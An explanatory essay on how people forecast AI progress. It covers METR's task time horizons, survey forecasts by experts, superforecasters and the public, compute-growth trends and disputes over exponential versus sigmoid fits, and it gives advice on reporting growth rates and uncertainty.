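Even people who know the trend well can underestimate AI progress. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, so the forecaster had already allowed for some acceleration. A month later, the same forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, that the predictions for software already felt "much too conservative".

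### When AI will manage eight-hour tasks

The Institute also asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, so models would reach 8 hours in September 2027 if task length doubled every seven months.

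These answers look more like exponential growth bias, but two of the groups gave dates later than even linear growth would imply. The experts' median for 2026 implies that the time horizon gains 1.9 hours in 8.4 months. At that constant pace, it would reach 8 hours in September 2028.

| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Date if the group's 2026 forecast continued in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
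| Superforecasters | 2028 | July 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 | September 2028 |
| Public | 2037 | April 2029 |

Only the superforecasters' date fits a straight line. The experts and the public must have either expected progress to slow or understood the two questions differently. "Eight hours or more" includes tasks that take weeks, and a model with an 80% time horizon of exactly eight hours would fail at most of those. Medians also don't show how each person's two answers fit together, so individual answers would be a better test.

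The public does not always expect slow progress. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which a representative sample of Americans guessed how many years it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The median guess was two years, excluding people who said it would never happen. Someone who expected AGI in 2025 could hardly expect to wait until 2037 for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. People may not have a settled view of AI growth that a survey can measure, and their answers may depend largely on what each question brings to mind.

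A median can also hide a belief that growth might speed up, because a forecaster who gives much faster growth a one-in-five chance may have nearly the same median forecast as one who rules it out. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast if AI had already outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The median estimates were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

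### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021 with professional forecasters. They greatly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and forecasters did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert thought the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved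 five, while earlier models had solved three in total, with no model solving more than one.

Low forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence of exponential growth bias, because the scores cannot exceed 100%. Forecasters can also be quite accurate about benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress.

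| What people forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

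Cybench was the only benchmark for which the forecast was far too low. Epoch AI found two likely reasons in the forecasters' comments. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum, so some forecasters may have ignored the limits of the scale.

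These forecasters were not typical of the public. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some of the people who expect the fastest progress overestimated it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that two of the project's own forecasters did worst on RE-Bench and a third forecaster did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they predicted more progress than occurred.

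Epoch AI's review helps explain why the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to grow two to three times a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old baseline accounts for only a small part of the error. Actual growth was about 4.8x, and the rest of the error came from expecting too small a growth factor. Exponential growth bias cannot explain this, because multiplying once by three needs no compounding.

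### Forecasts of spending on compute

In 2022 the Institute held a four-month forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question asked how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, later converted the answers for 2024 and 2050 into yearly growth and compared them with the range that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress:

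| Source | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6–11% |
| Experts | 6–20% |
| Epoch AI's model | 34–91% |

The gap is very large, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The tournament's forecasts cover 26 years, and no company could keep up the fastest rate for that long. At 91% a year, the cost of a training run would grow from $60 million in 2024 to more than a quadrillion dollars in 2050, roughly ten times the world's current annual output. The ranges also represent different degrees of confidence, and Epoch AI used research that came out after the tournament closed.

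The forecasters' written reasons show little sign of linear thinking. Some thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected technology companies to cut their budgets, or developers to run short of training data. One team wrongly expected companies to use less compute in the near term, and wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had built in 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 68 times as much compute as GPT-3.

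Some forecasters also compounded growth correctly. One team was asked how efficiently developers could train image-recognition systems in the future. From an observed 44-fold improvement in seven years, it correctly calculated that the same pace would bring a further 8.7-fold improvement in four years, or 222-fold in ten. Another team doubted that the trend would continue and wrote that such rates "usually revert to the mean".

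Small differences in yearly growth led to large differences in long-range forecasts. With Epoch AI's own inputs, its model gave 2036 as the median year for transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median was 2052 with inputs from the tournament's experts and 2065 with inputs from its superforecasters. Hadshar names spending growth as the biggest single reason for the difference. But the forecasters did not believe the model's conclusions. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median estimate was 3.75% when the Institute asked them directly.

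The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. If they tended to underestimate growth in general, their climate forecasts would more likely have been too low as well.

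### How the question changes the forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

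Researchers who gave probabilities expected it much later. The combined answers put the 50% date 34 years away for that half and 17 years away for the half who gave years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) lists the median answers before any statistical processing:

| Researchers who gave a number of years | Researchers who gave a probability |
|---|---|
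| 10% likely in 5 years | 10% likely within 10 years |
| 50% likely in 20 years | 30% likely within 20 years |
| 90% likely in 50 years | 50% likely within 40 years |

Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in their earlier surveys. They do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. A news report that quoted only one half of the sample could halve or double the reported wait, even if it quoted the answers accurately.

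The Swiss students who estimated growth in disease cases also gave answers that implied faster growth when the question asked for a date. LEAP's results seem to show the opposite. Its panellists stayed close to the trend when they forecast a level for December 2026, but their dates for eight-hour tasks were much later than the trend implied. However, the Institute did not assign those questions at random, and the one about eight-hour tasks covered a much longer period.

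An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. Other differences between the questions may also have contributed to the gap. Researchers asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving their overall forecast, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

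The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business publication, reports the next survey in the series, from December 2024, based on answers from 1,580 researchers. In that survey, the date is 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Adamczewski found that the earlier date for tasks gets far more publicity. He recommends combining the two questions and reporting two points instead of a single year. He summarizes the 2023 survey as showing that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

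### A share reported as a probability

The Institute initially misreported one of LEAP's early results as "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

In November 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote does not think the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, two panellists could both predict that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario, one with near-certainty and the other with little confidence. The commenter also pointed out that the scenario closest to reality may still not match it well, so even a true probability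 of being the closest match would not have been the chance of the scenario happening as described.

The Institute agreed to change its report and forum post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This wording is correct but harder to understand, and most readers probably want the probability of the scenario, which the question did not ask for. In the spring 2026 survey, the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%.

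Another summary caused a dispute in February 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, said in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's full report gave a very different account from its blog post. It objected to the word "bullish" in connection with superforecasters' views of when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark.

### The missing experiment

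There seems to be no published experiment that randomly varies how a figure for AI growth is worded or graphed. The closest match is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compares the two question forms used by Grace and colleagues, with about 520 AI researchers and 760 members of the public. But it asks about whether AI systems will have experiences of their own, not about a growth rate, and in the comparison people forecast each other's opinions.

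LEAP could fill the gap cheaply. The Institute could tell one random group of panellists that the time horizon doubles every seven months, tell another that it grows 3.3x a year, and ask both how long the horizon will be in three years if the trend continues. Asking them to assume that the trend continues would separate mistakes in compounding from doubts about the trend. The correct answer is about 35 times the starting value, however fast AI actually develops.

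## How a forecast should report growth

The seven-month doubling time is only one of several that METR has published for the time horizon. In January 2026 METR fitted its data from three different starting years and got three doubling times, the shortest less than half as long as the longest. A forecaster who quotes one of them needs to say which years it covers, how uncertain it is and what would count as a change, because readers can't work out any of this from the doubling time alone.

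### One dataset, three headlines

The best model in METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. The last column below shows what that horizon would become after a year of growth at each rate.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth factor | Time horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x a year | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x a year | 37 hours |
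| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x a year | 93 hours |

Depending on the growth rate it chose from this table, a newspaper could predict that AI will soon handle tasks of two working days or of more than two working weeks. METR's confidence interval for the rate since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The other two rates fall outside that interval, so it does not include the uncertainty from choosing a starting year.

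The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, it fell to 131 days because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. The old procedure penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and strong models' 50% horizons too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Lowering the starting level by 20% would lower each projection in the table by 20%, which is small compared with the fivefold difference between the top and bottom rows.

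Other choices affect the estimated horizon more than the correction did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but it would have been 7 hours 11 minutes if METR had counted only METR's private tasks. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon *fell* to 9 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Errors in the human completion times may also have inflated the result by a similar amount, though METR is very unsure how much.

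The long-run rates have barely changed since January. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's estimates on his site *Old/New*, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. METR estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours for that month's best model, Claude Mythos Preview. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the three rates give about 9, 11 and 16 hours for April 2026. The fastest rate came closest, but this is weak evidence for it because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks METR was using.

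The newsletter writer foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. This is good advice over long periods. Even at the older rate of doubling every 7 months, a horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in less than three months, whereas doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 makes the horizon about 11 times longer after two years. But *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's trend is visible over several years and gets lost in the noise over shorter periods, so most apparent changes in slope from one quarter to the next will be noise.

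### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

An older forecast shows how badly a short window of data can mislead. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

The figures given for this one result also varied. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, quotes OpenAI's original text as giving a doubling time of 3.5 months, while the chart's caption gave 3.43. OpenAI also called the trend "roughly a factor of 10 each year". Doubling every 3.5 months is growth of 10.8x a year, so rounding to 10x changes a five-year projection by about 40%.

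Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, based on 428 notable models published between 2010 and September 2025, is far lower than 11.5x a year. Epoch reports growth of 4.4x a year in the text and 4.7x (90% interval 4.3x to 5.2x) in the table of results. Over five years, growth of 4.4x a year compounds to about 1,600x, compared with about 200,000x at 11.5x a year.

Two differences could explain the gap. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, whereas Epoch AI included many small models. OpenAI's data also ended in 2017. Looking only at the very large models on Epoch AI's list over different periods can separate the two effects, at least roughly. GNMT, in the table below, is Google's 2016 translation system, the largest model on the list at that time.

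| From | To | Total growth | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | GNMT (September 2016) | 14,000x | 11x a year |
| GNMT (September 2016) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 76,000x | 3.6x a year |
| AlexNet (September 2012) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1.1 billion x | 5.1x a year |

Over the whole period, the compute used to train the large models grew 5.1x a year, close to Epoch AI's rate for all notable models. In the first four years it grew about as fast as OpenAI said. So most of the gap between OpenAI's rate and Epoch AI's comes from the period each covers, and little of it comes from OpenAI's preference for large models. Growth slowed sharply for a while after GNMT. The largest model on the list three years later used only 3.3 times as much compute as GNMT.

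The growth rate also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's 300,000x figure implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI aimed to be accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of that amount. On Epoch AI's figures, compute grew only 4.2x a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the two systems in OpenAI's title.

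OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years", though it added that past trends could not show how long. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to May 2020 would have given a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, released that month, used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the projection was almost 300 times too high after less than three years.

Carey (2018) gave a better reason for doubt in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, two months after OpenAI's analysis. He warned that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. He needed only an estimate of what the next few years of growth would cost, not a different curve.

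### The dispute over the curve

The same question has come up about time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then levels off. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, and concluded that AI capabilities might soon plateau.

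Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon therefore counts far more in their comparison than a 10% error on a two-minute one, which favours whichever curve best matches the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

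A sigmoid's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling. The fitted curve's inflection point is around June 2025, when the best models METR had tested had horizons of about 100 minutes on the tasks it then used, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than three times that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this failed forecast as its main example of people predicting that a trend will flatten just when they happen to be looking at it. Its other examples are forecasts of solar power and of falling birth rates.

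That rules out the simple sigmoid, but Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to reject. It treats a system's capability as the product of two parts, the underlying language model and its ability to reason step by step, each of which follows its own sigmoid. While one part levels off, the other can keep capability growing almost exponentially. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts for the period up to about July 2026, so the spring results could not show which was more accurate.

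Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they accepted that the growth might continue. *Position*, the later conference version, makes the bolder claim in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason also means that METR can't use the data to rule out a nearby ceiling.

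Other researchers expect growth to become faster than exponential. In its note on limitations, METR describes the argument that artificial general intelligence could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so for the horizon to become infinite by a particular date, each doubling must take less time than the one before.

If the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to 4.3 ÷ 0.1 = 43 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 86 months. Nobody can tell 5% from 10% with a few years of data. According to METR's note, changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of its first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

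The fairest test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It used four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on those, two straight lines fit best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models.

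Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of its eight curves has a ceiling, so the test provides little evidence about a future plateau. Its three accelerating measures also come mostly from mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use them in training.

For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that they will continue for about as long as they have already lasted. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting another t years. If AI's current era began in 2019, the trend was seven years old in 2026 and had a 22% chance of ending within two years.

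The rule is a reasonable starting point, but its answer depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The faster growth in time horizons since 2023 was only about three years old in 2026, so the rule gives it a one-in-four chance of ending within a year. Carey's method is better when a forecaster can use it, because money, electricity and chip supplies can be estimated.

### What a doubling time assumes

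"Task length is doubling every four months" suggests that it will double again in the next four months, but only the past doublings have been measured. A total such as "200 times as long as in 2023" reports the growth so far without implying that it will continue.

A doubling time can lead readers to expect a doubling that will never happen. When a quantity following a sigmoid reaches the inflection point, it is at half its ceiling, so it will never complete another doubling. It is still growing, though, and correctly converting its growth rate at that moment gives an ordinary doubling time, exactly twice the one at the start of the curve.

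A yearly growth factor has the same weakness when a writer puts it in the present tense. It is safer to write "doubled about every four months from 2023 to 2026" and to state the forecast in a separate sentence that begins with "if". The condition belongs in the same sentence as the projected number, because people often quote a forecast without the sentence next to it.

### Ranges, trust and official practice

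Some forecasters leave out the uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true number could be higher or lower, while a numerical range had little effect.

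This is a good reason to print ranges, but the findings may not fully apply to AI forecasts. The experiments used estimates of existing facts, such as unemployment, rather than forecasts. The top of an AI forecast's range may also be several times the bottom, and readers may react differently to a range that wide.

Statistical offices have rules for some of the problems faced by people who write about AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics distinguishes percentages from percentage points. When the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks went from 23% to 46%, it rose by 23 percentage points, or by 100%. The US Census Bureau tests the comparisons in its reports and normally states only those significant at the 10% level. A writer who followed that practice would not say that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, because Epoch AI found the change was not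 statistically significant.

Countries report economic growth over different periods. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's headline figure for quarterly growth is an annual rate, while the UK's is the change over the quarter, so the same growth is reported as 2% in the US and 0.5% in the UK. Both offices state which rate they use. These conventions suit economies that grow by a few per cent a year, but are of little use for growth of several hundred per cent.

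### A model statement

For a policymaker, a forecast of the time horizon could read:

> METR estimates that the length of software task the best AI models complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to about 16 hours in April 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Task length grew about 7x a year (range 5x to 11x), doubling every 4.3 months (3.5 to 5.3). If that rate continues, task length will reach about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, in April 2027 (plausible range one to six weeks). If the best model tested by then is still below 40 hours, on tests that can measure longer tasks, growth will have slowed sharply. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the April 2026 length was only about 3 hours.

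The support for its parts varies:

| Part of the statement | Reason for including it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task length in a person's time | Writers who shorten it to "capability" or "working time" change its meaning | Published misreadings |
| Start and end levels | Readers can picture them and check the growth | Judgment |
| Yearly factor | Many people misread percentages above 100 | Experiments on consumer products |
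| Doubling time | People can use it to estimate dates | One experiment on epidemics |
| Data period | Three periods give three rates | METR's data |
| Numerical ranges | They cost little trust | Experiments on official figures |
| Projected level | People who do the compounding themselves usually guess too low | Experiments on epidemics and savings |
| Forecast of one year | Longer forecasts depend more on the shape of the curve | Judgment |
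| Sign of a slowdown | Readers can tell later whether the forecast failed | Judgment |

Starting the trend in 2023 is also a judgment. It can be justified because METR measured all the models in that trend on one set of tasks and published an interval for the rate, and because adding a few more months of models hardly changed the result. Starting in 2019 would include older models that METR measured only on the earlier tasks, and starting in 2024 would leave fewer models. A cautious writer could add that the rate since 2019, about two-thirds as many doublings a year, gives 58 hours for April 2027 instead of 110.

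The headline uses the 50% horizon because it is more stable than the 80% horizon. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The statement also gives the 80% horizon because an official deciding what to delegate to AI will care more about it.

The range of one to six weeks is wide because both the growth rate and the starting level are uncertain. Growth of 5x to 11x from exactly 16 hours would give about 80 to 180 hours. But METR's error bars on the starting level have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and treating the two errors as independent widens the range to roughly 50 to 250 hours. This range still leaves out the chance that the trend changes, which is why the sentence begins with "if".

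The 40-hour threshold would detect a near-halt in growth but not a modest slowdown. If growth returned to its older rate of 3.6x a year, the best model would reach 58 hours and pass. A 60-hour threshold would detect that slowdown, but would also raise a false alarm if the April 2026 level had been too high. After two years, the faster rate would give about 780 hours and the older rate about 210, so the difference would be much easier to see.

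The threshold refers to the best model *tested* because METR does not test every model. In May 2026 its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, so a few months without a new record may only mean that METR has not yet measured the newest models. Anyone who updates the statement should take both levels from the same set of tasks, since a difference between two sets could look like growth.

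A version for the public has to fit in one sentence:

> In tests of software work, the best AI could do four-minute tasks about half the time in 2023 and two-day tasks about half the time by April 2026. At that pace, it would manage tasks of one to six weeks by April 2027.

It leaves out the yearly factor and the doubling time because the three task lengths already show the growth. It keeps "about half the time" because readers would otherwise assume that the AI usually succeeds, and "software work" because they would otherwise assume that it can do any job. If there is room for a few more words, the most useful addition is that the days and weeks are how long a skilled person would need.
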